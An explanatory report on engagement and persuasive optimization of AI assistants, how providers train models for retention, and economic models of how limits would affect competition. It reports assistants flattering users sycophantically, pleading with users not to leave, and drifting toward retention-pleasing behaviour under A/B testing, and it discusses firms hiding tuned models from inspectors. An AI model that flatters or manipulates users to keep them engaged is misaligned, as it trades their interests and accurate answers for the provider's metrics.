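# Limits on persuasive optimization and competition among AI assistant providers

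## What persuasive optimization is and how a limit could change competition

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. The company that offers an assistant, its provider, can train it to answer well, but also to keep people talking, please them, or nudge them toward a purchase or an opinion. *Persuasive optimization* is training, tuning or designing an AI system to change users' behavior or beliefs in the interest of the provider or an advertiser. *Engagement optimization* is the form that aims to increase use itself, such as time spent, messages sent or daily return visits.

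Some of this effort may do little except move users from one provider to another. If so, a limit could save all the firms money and leave them to compete on the quality of their assistants. A *limit* here means any binding restriction on persuasive optimization, by law or by agreement, and a *cap* is a limit set as a number, such as a maximum of two notifications a day. A limit could instead raise profits, or shift the tactics to areas the rule doesn't cover. The outcome depends largely on what the rule restricts, and it could apply at several stages of an assistant's development.

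### How an assistant comes to be optimized

A company starts with a language model that has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, then adjusts it in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for ChatGPT. Engineers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting assistant.

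Many of the scores are based on the judgments of paid raters, who compare answers under written guidelines. A second model, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices and can then score answers that no rater has read. Companies can do the same with the reactions of ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and gave it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. With real users, the rate of hearts rose 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and 28% at 0.3, while the helpfulness score fell by 4% and 16%. Replies became more cheerful. The most heavily tuned model also produced goodbyes in the middle of conversations, because people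 tend to leave hearts on goodbyes.

Choosing hearts made commercial sense. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This is only a correlation, but it means hearts can serve as a proxy for retention.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, another Meta team (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes models that it "optimized directly for product engagement metrics" rather than for a stand-in. The models power the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. The team also picked training examples using a model that predicted whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. So using paid raters is not a safeguard in itself, because the effect depends on what the company asks them to rate.

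The next step is the *A/B test*, a live experiment that gives random groups of users different versions of a product and compares what they do. Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to a new model and 10% to the current one for a week, then compared two measures. "Breadth" is the share of periods in that week in which a user was active, averaged over the group. "Depth" is the amount of use per active user. Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch beat the previous version, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The exception had scored unusually well on user traffic with the reward model, which only estimates what people will do, but its depth fell 2.9% in the A/B test.

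A/B testing can select for retention even when nobody has trained a model for it. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* compares this to evolution. If a company ships only the versions that keep users, any trait that keeps them survives, whether that is a better answer or a needless follow-up question. The essay suggests that the pressure has been weak so far because each test yields only a single yes or no. Still, the pressure is real. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in A/B tests but turned out to be strikingly sycophantic, and withdrew it within days.

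*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that a sycophantic answer need not contain a factual error. Fact-checking will therefore miss some sycophancy.

Companies can also change an assistant without retraining its model, through the system prompt and the interface. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation, and a company can rewrite it overnight. Businesses that build products on another company's model write their own system prompts, within limits the developer sets, so the developer is not the only firm that can tune the model's behaviour. Interface features such as memory and notifications can change how often people come back without any change to the model. OpenAI's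 *ChatGPT release notes*, for example, describe an agent, the "dot", that texts its user unprompted with updates and shares its memory with the ChatGPT app.

### Where help shades into something else

Persuasion can serve the person being persuaded. For example, a user might ask an assistant to nudge them every evening to take a blood-pressure tablet, and the assistant might repeat the nudge until the user confirms.

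An example of engagement optimization is a chatbot that pleads with users to stay when they say goodbye. This comes up most with the *companion chatbot*, a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing emotional or social relationship. The definition includes "or used" because people also turn to general assistants for company, though legal definitions vary on this. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of companion chatbots that resist users' leaving, also found that platforms were developing ways to charge for the interaction, including limits on dialogue.

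Steering users for an advertiser is a different business. For example, a user who spends several messages planning a new kitchen might be shown a sponsored oven. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes roughly this process in ChatGPT's advertising system, where a language model interprets what the user wants over several turns and the system runs an auction and serves the sponsored placement. In a stronger form, the payment would influence the assistant's own recommendation.

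Real cases are harder to classify than these examples because the same change often makes a product both better and harder to put down. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported an update that improved both accuracy and personalization, and noted that both could deepen people's reliance. Over the versions that raised engagement at Meta, the share of replies that broke instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. The engagement figures can't show whether users came back because the characters had hooked them or because the characters followed instructions better. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success but still tracks daily, weekly and monthly return, on the ground that people return to what is useful. However, people also return to habit-forming products such as slot machines.

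One approach is to ask what the user wants on reflection. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". This principle seems right, but it is awkward for an inspector to apply because logs record how many messages users send, not what they would endorse on reflection. What is acceptable also depends on context. The evaluation checklist in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) flags phrases such as "I'm always here for you", with an exception where the user has asked for a companion.

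### What providers compete for, and the cost of stopping alone

Providers compete first for users, because users bring revenue. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based access for developers as its sources of revenue, and puts ChatGPT's audience above a billion people a week. Advertising, the newest of these sources, launched in February 2026 and is growing quickly. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. Its annualized revenue was $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), up from $2 billion before the holiday period. The higher figure may not last, because it projects a full year's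 revenue from a shopping peak.

A provider's source of revenue affects what is worth optimizing. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten minutes a day as for three hours, so a subscription business mostly needs people to return and not cancel. An advertising business has a reason to want longer conversations, because they offer more places for ads. Both want data from users' conversations, which at Meta supplied the prompts and training examples for the next version.

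A provider's new users may be new to AI assistants or may have come from a rival. Economists call the second case *business stealing*. *Combative advertising* moves customers between rivals without enlarging the market. To the extent that engagement optimization works the same way, providers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all do better if they all stopped, but any provider that stopped alone would do worse.

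How much worse this gets depends on how easily users switch between services. Users may use several competing services at once (*multi-homing*) or only one (*single-homing*). *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of active and fairly technical users, found that multi-homing was widespread and switching was easy. Such users can shift most of their conversations to a rival without closing an account, but they can also leave an assistant that has become cloying. In models of attention, this trade-off is called *addictiveness*, meaning a design choice that lowers the value of joining a service but increases the pull to spend more time on it.

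There is some evidence that companies feel penalized for restraint. *Friend or Tool?* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a cooler tone in August 2025, complaints led it to partly restore the previous model within 24 hours. That October, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competitive pressure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the new model was not connecting with users emotionally and that the company wanted 5% more daily users by the end of the year. These events show that managers feared losing users, but they don't measure how many left because of the tone. GPT-5 differed from its predecessor in more than warmth, and users who complained loudly did not necessarily leave.

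### Four kinds of limit

A rule can restrict the *training objective*. It might forbid a company from rewarding a model for predicted retention or session length, or from using those metrics to choose between versions. This addresses the cause, but an inspector would need the company's internal records to check compliance. Proxies are also a problem, because a ban on training for retention would not cover Meta's use of hearts as a training signal unless it included signals that only correlate with retention.

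A rule can instead ban *named features*, such as guilt-laden farewells, cliffhangers or unrequested notifications. Outsiders can check many of these by using the product, but the rule covers only the features its drafters thought of. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) distinguishes features that companies choose deliberately, such as a warm manner or humanlike cues, from sycophancy, which may emerge from training without anyone choosing it. Deliberate features are easy to name in a rule, but companies can't simply switch off emergent sycophancy. A ban on retention rewards might not remove it either, since ratings by people who like agreement can be enough to produce it.

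Limits on *measured outcomes* apply to results rather than methods. Examples are a maximum score on a standard test of sycophancy, or a cap on the share of users who spend more than a set number of hours a day with an assistant. Choosing the number is difficult. A cap on hours counts a student's long evening of revision as well as a lonely person's compulsive use. It can also miss pleasing behaviour. The heart-trained models at Meta asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close conversations, so they would probably have met a limit on time even though their helpfulness fell.

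The last kind of limit targets the *source of revenue*. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, includes proposals to ban paid influence over a chatbot's answers and to strictly separate the staff who optimize advertising from the staff who shape the model's behaviour. These measures weaken the motive to steer users on advertisers' behalf, but they don't address a companion app that earns its revenue from subscriptions and needs its users to stay attached.

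### Four possible results and their signs

Suppose two equal providers each spend $100 million a year tuning their assistants to bring users back every day, and their efforts cancel out. If a limit stopped this spending, what would happen to the money and the tactic?

Under *redirection*, the firms put the effort they saved into product quality or lower prices. Evidence of this would be a fall in price, or a rise in product spending followed by better results on independent tests, that exceeds the change at comparable providers without the limit. The comparison is essential because assistants have been improving so quickly that an improvement would follow almost any rule, whether or not the rule caused it.

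Under *softened competition*, the firms keep the saved money as profit and compete less. Margins rise while prices hold or go up, and product spending stays flat. Market shares may also stabilize, because newcomers have lost one way to win users from established firms. The first year's accounts look the same as under redirection, because both begin with a drop in spending on the restricted tactic. Users might still be better off if the tactic was harming them, but they don't get a better or cheaper assistant.

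*Substitution* means that firms switch to another persuasive tactic that the limit does not cover. For example, a firm that stops sending notifications might start ending replies with a teaser. Substitution is likely when the restricted tactic declines and a similar one increases at about the same time, often with little change in total usage. Flat usage alone is weak evidence, because usage would also stay flat if the restricted tactic had never worked.

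With *concealment*, firms keep using the limited tactic and hide it from users or inspectors. The sign is a difference between the model an inspector tests and the one customers get, or between a company's declared objectives and its internal records, which might still include retention under a name like "satisfaction". A firm that conceals is already breaking the rule. Broader wording, which is the remedy when firms substitute another tactic and obey the rule as written, won't help here unless someone can examine the firm's deployed models and internal records.

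The results can also be mixed. One of the two providers might spend $40 million on accuracy, keep $30 million, and spend the rest on a friendlier voice, which no rule covers. Its test scores and profit margins would then both rise.

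## Economic theory of advertising that only moves customers between rivals

Economists have studied combative advertising for more than a century. In 1919 Alfred Marshall contrasted repetitive messages, apparently meant to take buyers from a rival, with "constructive" advertising, which tells people what is for sale and where. Later models are about cigarettes, cars and soft drinks, but they also fit the case of the two AI providers whose efforts cancel out. Their predictions differ on what happens to prices, profits and newcomers when the effort stops.

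### A worked prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two firms share a revenue of 100, and a persuasion campaign costs 20. If neither firm runs one, each earns 50. If only one does, it takes 80 and keeps 60 after paying for the campaign, while its rival earns 20. If both do, the campaigns cancel out, and each firm takes 50 and keeps 30.

| | Rival does not persuade | Rival persuades |
|---|---|---|
| Firm does not persuade | 50 | 20 |
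| Firm persuades | 60 | 30 |

Each firm earns more by persuading, whatever its rival does. Persuading earns it 60 instead of 50 if the rival holds back, and 30 instead of 20 if the rival persuades too. So both firms persuade and earn 30 each, although each would earn 50 if neither did. A ban that both obey raises each firm's profit by 20.

Nothing in the example makes the firms spend that 20 on quality. Customers still pay 100 in total, and a firm that keeps the money loses no customers to its rival. Unless something else changes, the result is weaker competition.

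The dilemma also requires that a firm earn more by persuading alone than by holding back. If a lone persuader could take only 60 of the revenue, it would keep 40 after paying for persuasion, which is less than the 50 it earns by holding back, so neither firm would want to start.

Companies and trade associations are often the main opponents of advertising bans, as Motta (2011) points out in *Advertising bans*, even though the example implies that a ban would benefit them. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the example fixes revenue at 100, so persuasion can't affect what firms charge, whereas in most of the models below it can.

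### Three views of why people respond

What people lose when advertising stops depends on why they responded to it. *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* (Bagwell, 2003) surveys the literature and finds three views of why people respond.

The *persuasive* view, dominant in the first half of the twentieth century, holds that advertising changes people's tastes and creates differences between brands that have little to do with the products. Buyers become less willing to switch for a lower price, so firms charge more. New firms also have to win over buyers who are already loyal to established brands. If this view is right, a limit on advertising should lower prices and make it easier for new firms to enter the market.

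Economists of the Chicago School developed the *informative* view in the 1960s. Buyers don't know every seller and price, and finding out takes time. Advertising makes this information easier to get, so buyers are readier to switch and prices fall. Phillip Nelson extended this view to advertisements that contain no facts. He argued that efficient firms gain most from extra customers, so heavy advertising suggests that a firm offers a good deal. On the informative view, a limit on advertising protects sellers that buyers already know.

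In the *complementary* view, tastes stay the same and advertising is something people consume along with the product. A watch may bring its owner more prestige because other people have seen the advertisements. A limit on advertising then takes away part of what the buyer was paying for.

Bagwell concludes that the evidence supports no single view in every setting. The informative, persuasive and complementary views can all apply to the same AI assistant. A message that the assistant can now read spreadsheets is informative, and a counter that makes someone feel guilty about missing a day is persuasive. A companion chatbot's affectionate manner fits the complementary view rather well, since warmth is much of what its users want.

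### Is there too much persuasion?

The best-known argument that persuasive advertising is excessive comes from Dixit and Norman's *Advertising And Welfare* (1978). When advertising changes what people want, it is unclear which tastes to judge the outcome by. Dixit and Norman showed that persuasive advertising is excessive whether one uses people's tastes before the advertising or after it, provided the same tastes are used for both sides of the comparison.

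Take a firm without rivals that sells 1,000 units. A further campaign costs $110 and lets it raise the price by ten cents, which brings in $100 from units it was selling anyway. The campaign also generates a few extra sales, worth $30 more than they cost to produce. The firm gains $20. But the $100 is only a transfer from buyers to the firm. Society has spent $110 to get $30 of value, a loss of $80. For small changes, the general formula is

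change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (units already sold × rise in price).

A firm that has chosen its most profitable level of advertising would lose almost nothing by cutting back slightly, while its buyers would gain from the lower price. So the firm is advertising too much. Dixit and Norman found that this argument is stronger when several firms compete, because part of each firm's gain is then its rivals' loss. Bagwell notes that advertising can be excessive in such markets even when it lowers the price.

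Fisher and McGowan (1979), in *Advertising and Welfare*, replied to Dixit and Norman's article of the same title. As Bagwell explains it, they objected that the calculation ignores any benefit existing buyers get from the advertising. If the prestige makes each of the 1,000 units worth twelve cents more to its buyer, buyers gain $120, and the $80 loss becomes a $40 gain. Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, argued that Dixit and Norman's method also omits the gains from allocating the product to the people who value it most, who may change because of advertising when there is more than one consumer.

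Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy extended the complementary view in 1993. In their model, the amount of advertising enters a person's preferences directly, as a "good" if the person likes it and a "bad" if not, and either way it makes the advertised product more attractive. Bagwell explains that if people like the advertising and it doesn't raise the price, a monopolist supplies too little of it, because the firm can't collect all of the benefit that buyers receive. Becker and Murphy argue that this also holds for advertising people dislike, as long as they voluntarily accept it in return for something else, as viewers do with commercials and television programs.

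These replies show that advertising which changes tastes isn't automatically wasteful, but they are less convincing as a defense of combative persuasion. Becker and Murphy's result concerns a monopolist, which has no rivals to take customers from. Bagwell treats the question as open when there are several firms, because business stealing pushes toward too much advertising while the benefit firms don't collect pushes toward too little. The argument from voluntary acceptance also fails when people can't avoid the advertising, as with Bagwell's example of an objectionable advertisement on a passing bus. AI assistants are somewhere in between. Users can leave the service, but they can't take an answer without the flattery mixed into it, and they may not notice the flattery.

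### Persuasion can raise prices or lower them

The persuasive view implies that combative advertising makes buyers more loyal and raises prices. In *A Theory of Combative Advertising*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2006) found that it can also make buyers less loyal and lower prices.

Their model places two firms at opposite ends of a street, with customers spread evenly between them. A customer's position represents their taste. Someone at the left end wants exactly what the left-hand firm sells, and someone in the middle doesn't mind which firm they buy from. Every customer buys from one of the two firms, so advertising can't enlarge the market, and each firm uses it only to pull customers toward its own end. The firms choose how much to advertise and then set their prices.

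When both firms advertise equally and production costs nothing, each charges

p = t / (1 + k − 6ak + 6bk²).

Here *t* measures how much customers dislike a product that doesn't match their taste, and *k* is the amount of advertising, from 0 to 1. How strongly customers respond to advertising is measured by *a*, and how quickly that response wears off by *b*. The denominator is the concentration of customers at the midpoint of the street, which is 1 when nobody advertises. When more customers are in the middle, more will switch for a small discount, so the price is lower.

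If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, any amount of advertising raises the price above its starting point, because the two pulls empty the middle of the street and create what Chen and colleagues call "partisan" customers. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.055, a little advertising raises the price by about 3% at most, but advertising above a level of 0.61 pushes the price below its starting point. The firms keep increasing their advertising beyond that level because each has a reason to do so until it reaches 0.95, where the price is about 10% below its starting point. By then, the campaigns have led customers to see merit in both products and care less about which they buy.

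This calculation assumes that advertising is free, so the firms' entire loss comes from lower prices. That makes it a different prisoner's dilemma from the one in the table, where the loss was the cost of the campaigns. In the published version, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2009) describe it as an "advertising war" that leads to a "price war". A ban on advertising would end both and raise the price by about 11%, benefiting the firms at their customers' expense.

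More expensive advertising can increase profits when customers respond only weakly to it, because both firms buy less of it and compete less on price. A tax on advertising or a costly reporting rule might therefore benefit the firms it applies to.

Chen and colleagues tested whether advertising can make people more indifferent between brands in an experiment with 164 students at an American business school. The students divided 100 points between two competing brands, watched commercials for both, and divided the points again. They did this for five pairs, including Visa and Mastercard, BMW and Audi, and Duracell and Energizer. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, so the team also ran tests to rule out this effect. Preferences for cars and credit cards moved closer together, with weaker evidence of the same for toothpaste. Preferences for batteries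 moved further apart.

The team then calculated the prices implied by the students' answers. On the model's scale, the price fell from 0.68 to 0.52 for BMW and from 0.48 to 0.41 for Audi. Nobody charged these prices, and a single viewing in a laboratory is very different from years of brand advertising. The experiment establishes that both reactions occur, but not which is more common, which is the important question for a regulator.

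### When a ban raises consumption or profits

Chen and colleagues hold the total number of buyers fixed, while Motta lets it vary and separates two ways advertising can change how much people buy. The *expansion effect* is the extra demand advertising creates at a given price. The *price effect* is the change in demand that can result when advertising changes the prices firms charge.

When advertising lowers prices, as local advertisements that list prices tend to do, a ban reduces consumption both by raising prices and by removing the demand that advertising created. When advertising builds brand images and raises prices, a ban removes the extra demand but also makes the product cheaper, so total consumption can rise or fall. A rise is more likely if the advertising brought in few new buyers and raised prices substantially. Motta expects this mainly in mature markets where the products are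 hard to tell apart without their branding, such as cigarettes and colas.

An illustrative calculation with Motta's equations shows how much advertising can raise prices. It assumes that advertising adds nothing to demand at a given price and only makes two products seem more different. At a moderate level of advertising, each firm charges 4.29 and the two together sell 2.29 units. Without advertising, they charge 2.50 and sell 3.00. A ban on advertising therefore saves each firm 0.50 in advertising costs but reduces its revenue by 1.15, leaving it 0.65 worse off.

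Advertising protects firms from competing on price, and that protection can be worth more than the advertising costs. This may explain why firms fight bans. Motta quotes a Philip Morris manager who predicted that without image advertising, "price will become the main factor in seizing market share".

In this model, a ban raises profits only if the products are already very different without advertising and the advertising mostly moves buyers between firms. Motta also considers a version in which advertising makes people willing to pay more for a brand without making the brands seem more different. If that advertising only moves customers between firms, a ban leaves total consumption unchanged, and profits are more likely to rise the more each firm's advertising hurts its rival. This version is close to the simple dilemma in the table. Whether a ban helps the firms therefore depends less on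 how combative the advertising is than on whether it also makes the products seem more different.

A limit on persuasive optimization could lead providers to compete with lower prices or more generous free plans, and people may then use AI assistants more. That is a concern if the limit is meant to reduce compulsive use, but it may not be a failure if the limit has another purpose.

### Limits and newcomers

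Motta assumes a fixed number of identical firms, so the model leaves out one of the main objections to advertising bans, which is that they hurt new firms more than established ones. A new firm needs some way to attract customers, while an established firm can rely on its reputation for a while.

Doraszelski and Markovich (2007), in *Advertising dynamics and competitive advantage*, modeled how advertising competition develops over time. Each of two firms has a stock of goodwill that grows with advertising and shrinks as customers forget. When advertising is cheap relative to the size of the market, a firm that falls behind has reason to catch up, and the market ends up with two large firms of similar size. When advertising is five times as expensive relative to the market, the smaller firm gives up, because extra goodwill is worth less to a firm facing a strong rival and no longer justifies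 the price. One firm then ends up with an expected 87% of the market and the other with 4%, and the remaining customers buy from neither.

Doraszelski and Markovich conclude that regulating or banning advertising could let one firm dominate the market, because such restrictions make customers more expensive to reach. They cite studies that found greater concentration after restrictions on cigarette and beer advertising. Economists who held the persuasive view had expected restrictions to reduce concentration, because they saw advertising as a barrier that keeps new firms out.

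The argument works better for partial restrictions than for complete bans. In the model, when advertising becomes extremely expensive, neither firm advertises, the leader's goodwill fades, and the two split the market evenly. A complete ban that nobody could get around should eventually have the same effect, but this could take a long time, and a newcomer may run out of money before the leader's reputation fades. Real bans also tend to leave some expensive routes to customers open, and in that situation the smaller firm gives up. The model isn't purely about business stealing, because goodwill can also attract people who would otherwise have bought from neither firm.

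### Does the saved money reach the product?

None of these models includes spending on quality, so they can't show firms redirecting money to it. Suppose each of the two firms in the earlier example could spend its extra 20 on a better product and take 30 of revenue from its rival. Both would do it, and both would be back at a profit of 30, but this time customers would get better products. If the better product attracted only 15 of revenue, neither firm would spend the money on it.

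However, the firms had the same opportunity before the ban. If improving the product was worth 20, a firm with access to funds should already have been doing it, whether or not it also ran a campaign. The ban could change this only if persuasion had been hindering improvement. Persuasion might have used up scarce staff or computing power, or it might have weakened the reward for quality, because people who are attached to one product don't notice that another has improved.

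Cavenaile, Celik and colleagues (2024), in *Style over substance*, estimated this effect across the American economy. In their model, firms compete through both advertising and research, and one firm's advertising makes its rivals' products look worse. They fitted the model to data on publicly listed companies and found that removing advertising from it raised both research spending and economic growth. This is the clearest theoretical support for redirection, though Cavenaile and colleagues stress that the result depends on the fitted values. With different values, advertising and research could rise and fall together.

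Even so, people in the model were worse off without advertising, by the equivalent of 0.86% of their consumption. Advertising had steered demand toward the most productive firms, and losing this effect outweighed the faster growth. A tax did better than a ban because it reduced competitive spending on advertising while the more productive firms still advertised more than the others. The result held in a version where advertising was partly deceptive. It may still not carry over to AI assistants, because it requires the best firms to do the most persuading, and nobody has shown that the assistant that flatters most is also the most capable.

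### What one would need to know about AI assistants

Applying this theory requires knowing where the extra use comes from. Suppose a new notification adds 100 hours of use. If 70 of them come from rival assistants, 10 from people who had never used an assistant, and 20 from sleep or other activities, only the 70 are business stealing. Providers can't separate these sources with A/B tests, because a test inside one service doesn't record what people stopped doing elsewhere. Separating them would require data on the same people across several services.

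The effect on switching matters just as much. Months of using a persuasive assistant could make users less willing to move to a rival that is $5 a month cheaper or noticeably better at their work, in which case a limit on persuasion should sharpen competition. Persuasion could also make users see assistants as interchangeable and switch more readily, in which case a limit could soften competition. An assistant that remembers a user's life and speaks warmly about it probably makes that user loyal, while people who use three equally charming assistants may stop caring which one they open. Because many users pay nothing, "price" here would have to include usage limits and the number of advertisements.

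Predicting how a limit would affect newcomers requires knowing how quickly users' attachment to an assistant fades and whether small providers rely on the restricted tactic more than large ones do. For example, a limit on warmth would hurt a start-up whose main attraction is a lively personality more than a company whose assistant comes installed on phones.

When persuasion only moves users between rival providers, whether a limit on persuasion changes a provider's incentive to improve its assistant depends on how many users the improvement would gain with and without persuasion by rivals. If the gain is the same in both cases, the limit gives the provider no new reason to improve.

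The example at the start set the cost of persuasion at 20, but it could be much lower for AI assistants. Adding a line to the system prompt that tells the model to end with a question costs almost nothing, so banning it would free almost no money for anything else. Persuasion may do more harm by lowering quality, as with Meta's heart-trained models, which became less helpful. A limit on that kind of training could improve the assistant directly, even if the provider spent no more money on it.

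## Models of firms that compete for users' attention

In most models of advertising, persuasion costs money but doesn't change the product. An assistant that flatters users or pleads with them to stay, however, is a worse product. Economists who study social media and online games have modeled firms that gain users' time by making their own services worse. In these models, some limits help users a great deal, while others do almost nothing.

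### Worse to join, harder to put down

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, consider one user and one or more platforms. The platforms are free and earn revenue from the time the user spends on them. Events happen in this order:

1. All the platforms choose their addictiveness, *d*, at the same time.
2. The user sees these choices and joins all, some or none of the platforms.
3. The user divides their attention among the platforms they joined.

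A user who gives attention *a* to a platform with addictiveness *d* gets utility u(a, d) from it. Utility rises with attention, at a decreasing rate. Higher addictiveness lowers the utility of any given amount of attention, but raises the utility gained from adding a little more. The total attention a user gives also causes them a loss C, such as lost work, and can't exceed a fixed amount, A.

Ichihashi and Kim use habits to explain why a worse service makes an extra minute more valuable. Early use sets a reference point, and later the user enjoys only what goes beyond it. An addictive platform raises the reference point, so the user needs more time there to feel equally satisfied. Someone who foresees this avoids the platform, but would spend more time on it than on a milder one once the habit had formed. They describe a long-run self who decides which platforms to join and a short-run self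 who decides how long to spend on them.

The other example does not involve addiction. A platform requires personal data at sign-up, which reduces the user's privacy, and then uses the data to make each minute on the platform more rewarding. An AI assistant that remembers details about its users' lives is rather similar.

Raising *d* therefore gets a platform more time from a user who has joined, but if *d* is too high, the user won't join. When there are several platforms, each raises *d* until the user is indifferent between keeping that platform and dropping it.

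### A worked example

Ichihashi and Kim illustrate the model with u(a, d) = 1 − e^−(a−d) and an attention cost of 0.5a. Suppose the user has 0.6 units of attention in total.

If there is only one platform and *d* is zero, the user would like to give it about 0.693 of attention, the point where the value of extra attention falls to its cost of 0.5. The user has only 0.6, so the platform already gets all of it. The platform therefore gains nothing from addictiveness and sets *d* = 0. The user's surplus, meaning utility minus the cost of attention, is 1 − e^−0.6 − 0.3, or about 0.151.

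With two platforms, the user divides attention so that a little more is worth the same on both. The first platform gets

a₁ = 0.3 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

If it raises *d* to 0.05 while its rival stays at zero, its attention rises to 0.325 and the rival's falls to 0.275. The total is still 0.6, so the entire gain is business stealing. The rival has the same incentive, and both end up where the user gets as much from one platform as from two:

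2(1 − e^−(0.3−d)) − 0.3 = 1 − e^−(0.6−d) − 0.3.

This gives *d* ≈ 0.070 and a surplus of about 0.112, so the user is worse off than with one platform. Each platform gets 0.3, the same as if neither were addictive.

A cap that holds both platforms at *d* = 0 raises the surplus to about 0.218 and leaves each platform's attention at 0.3. The user gains because the platforms stop making their services worse. The gain doesn't depend on redirection, since the platforms had no spending to redirect.

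The comparison with a single platform depends on an assumption about how that platform chooses between equally profitable values of *d*. It gets 0.6 whether *d* is zero or slightly higher, and Ichihashi and Kim assume that it chooses the value that is best for the user. If it instead chose the highest *d* the user would tolerate, competition would help the user even when attention is scarce. They show that the assumption is unnecessary if addictiveness costs something to produce, as it usually does.

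### When competition protects users

The result changes when the user has more attention to give. If total attention is 1, a single platform can lengthen use by being addictive. It sets *d* ≈ 0.307, takes all of the user's attention and leaves them with no surplus. Two rivals set *d* ≈ 0.163 and leave a surplus of about 0.072, because the user can drop a platform that becomes too unpleasant and spend the time on the other. In this example, two rivals are better for the user than one platform once total attention exceeds about 0.81.

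Ichihashi and Kim also suggest that the total can represent how much addictive features lengthen overall use. Business stealing dominates when the total is low and these features add little use, while the user's freedom to leave matters more when the total is high and they add a lot.

Total attention also affects whether firms oppose a limit. If it is 2, each firm sets *d* ≈ 0.307 and gets one unit of attention. Capping *d* at zero reduces that to 0.693, so each firm loses almost a third of its revenue, while the user's surplus rises from zero to about 0.307. Firms would oppose this cap, but they would have no reason to if total attention were 0.6.

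Platforms might even ask for a joint cap if addictiveness is expensive. Suppose that total attention is 0.6 again and that choosing *d* costs a platform 5d². Each platform raises *d* to 0.05, where the cost of a further small increase equals the value of the attention it would win. It pays 0.0125 and keeps 0.2875. With a joint cap at zero, it keeps 0.3, and the user's surplus rises from about 0.142 to 0.218. Ichihashi and Kim prove more generally (Corollary 1) that platforms earn more under a joint cap when addictiveness is costly enough. A voluntary agreement would still be fragile, since the first small increase in *d* costs almost nothing and takes attention from the rival.

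### Limits on time, choice and revenue

A regulator may be unable to control addictiveness directly. With total attention at 0.6, the alternatives compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Addictiveness | User's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Two rivals, no limit | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| Cap on addictiveness at zero | 0 | 0.218 |
| Best limit on total time (0.54) | 0.058 | 0.113 |
| Limit of 0.3 on each platform | 0 | 0.218 |
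| User may join only one platform | 0 | 0.151 |
| Platforms charge subscriptions | 0 | 0.084 |

A limit on users' total time does little to make rival platforms less addictive, because they still compete for the time it allows. It works well against a single platform, whose only reason to be addictive is to lengthen total use. A limit on each platform also prevents business stealing, since a platform that has reached its limit can't take more time from its rival. But to set these limits, the regulator would have to know how long people would spend on each service if it weren't addictive, and real users differ widely.

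People can't solve the problem by limiting themselves individually, either. In a version of the model with many users, no single person's limit changes what the platforms do, so everyone chooses the highest limit available, even though they would all gain if they lowered their limits together.

The single-homing result is surprising because regulators often want people to use several services. If the user can join only one platform, the less addictive one gets all their attention, so each lowers *d* below the other's until it reaches zero. When the user can join both, a platform can take time from its rival without offering the better service.

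Subscriptions also remove the motive to make a platform addictive, because a platform that charges a flat fee earns nothing from extra attention, and addictiveness only reduces what people will pay. Yet the user in the example ends up worse off than with free, addictive services. Each platform can charge what it adds for someone who already has the other, which is 0.218 − 0.151 = 0.067. After paying both fees, the user is left with 0.218 − 2 × 0.067 = 0.084.

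Free platforms have to leave the user better off than subscription services do because the user can make a stronger threat to drop one platform and spend the saved time on the other. This threat is stronger when the remaining service rewards extra time heavily, as an addictive one does. Ichihashi and Kim prove that users always prefer the free services when attention involves no disutility and there are at least two platforms. The proof assumes a user who correctly foresees the effects of addictiveness, so it is not a general argument against subscriptions.

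### What replaces a limited tactic

A cap on *d* covers every addictive feature at once, whereas a real rule usually covers only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a way to think about the effects of such a partial rule. It models workers who divide their effort among several tasks. If a school pays teachers for test results, teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it more, or by removing the rewards for tasks that compete with it.

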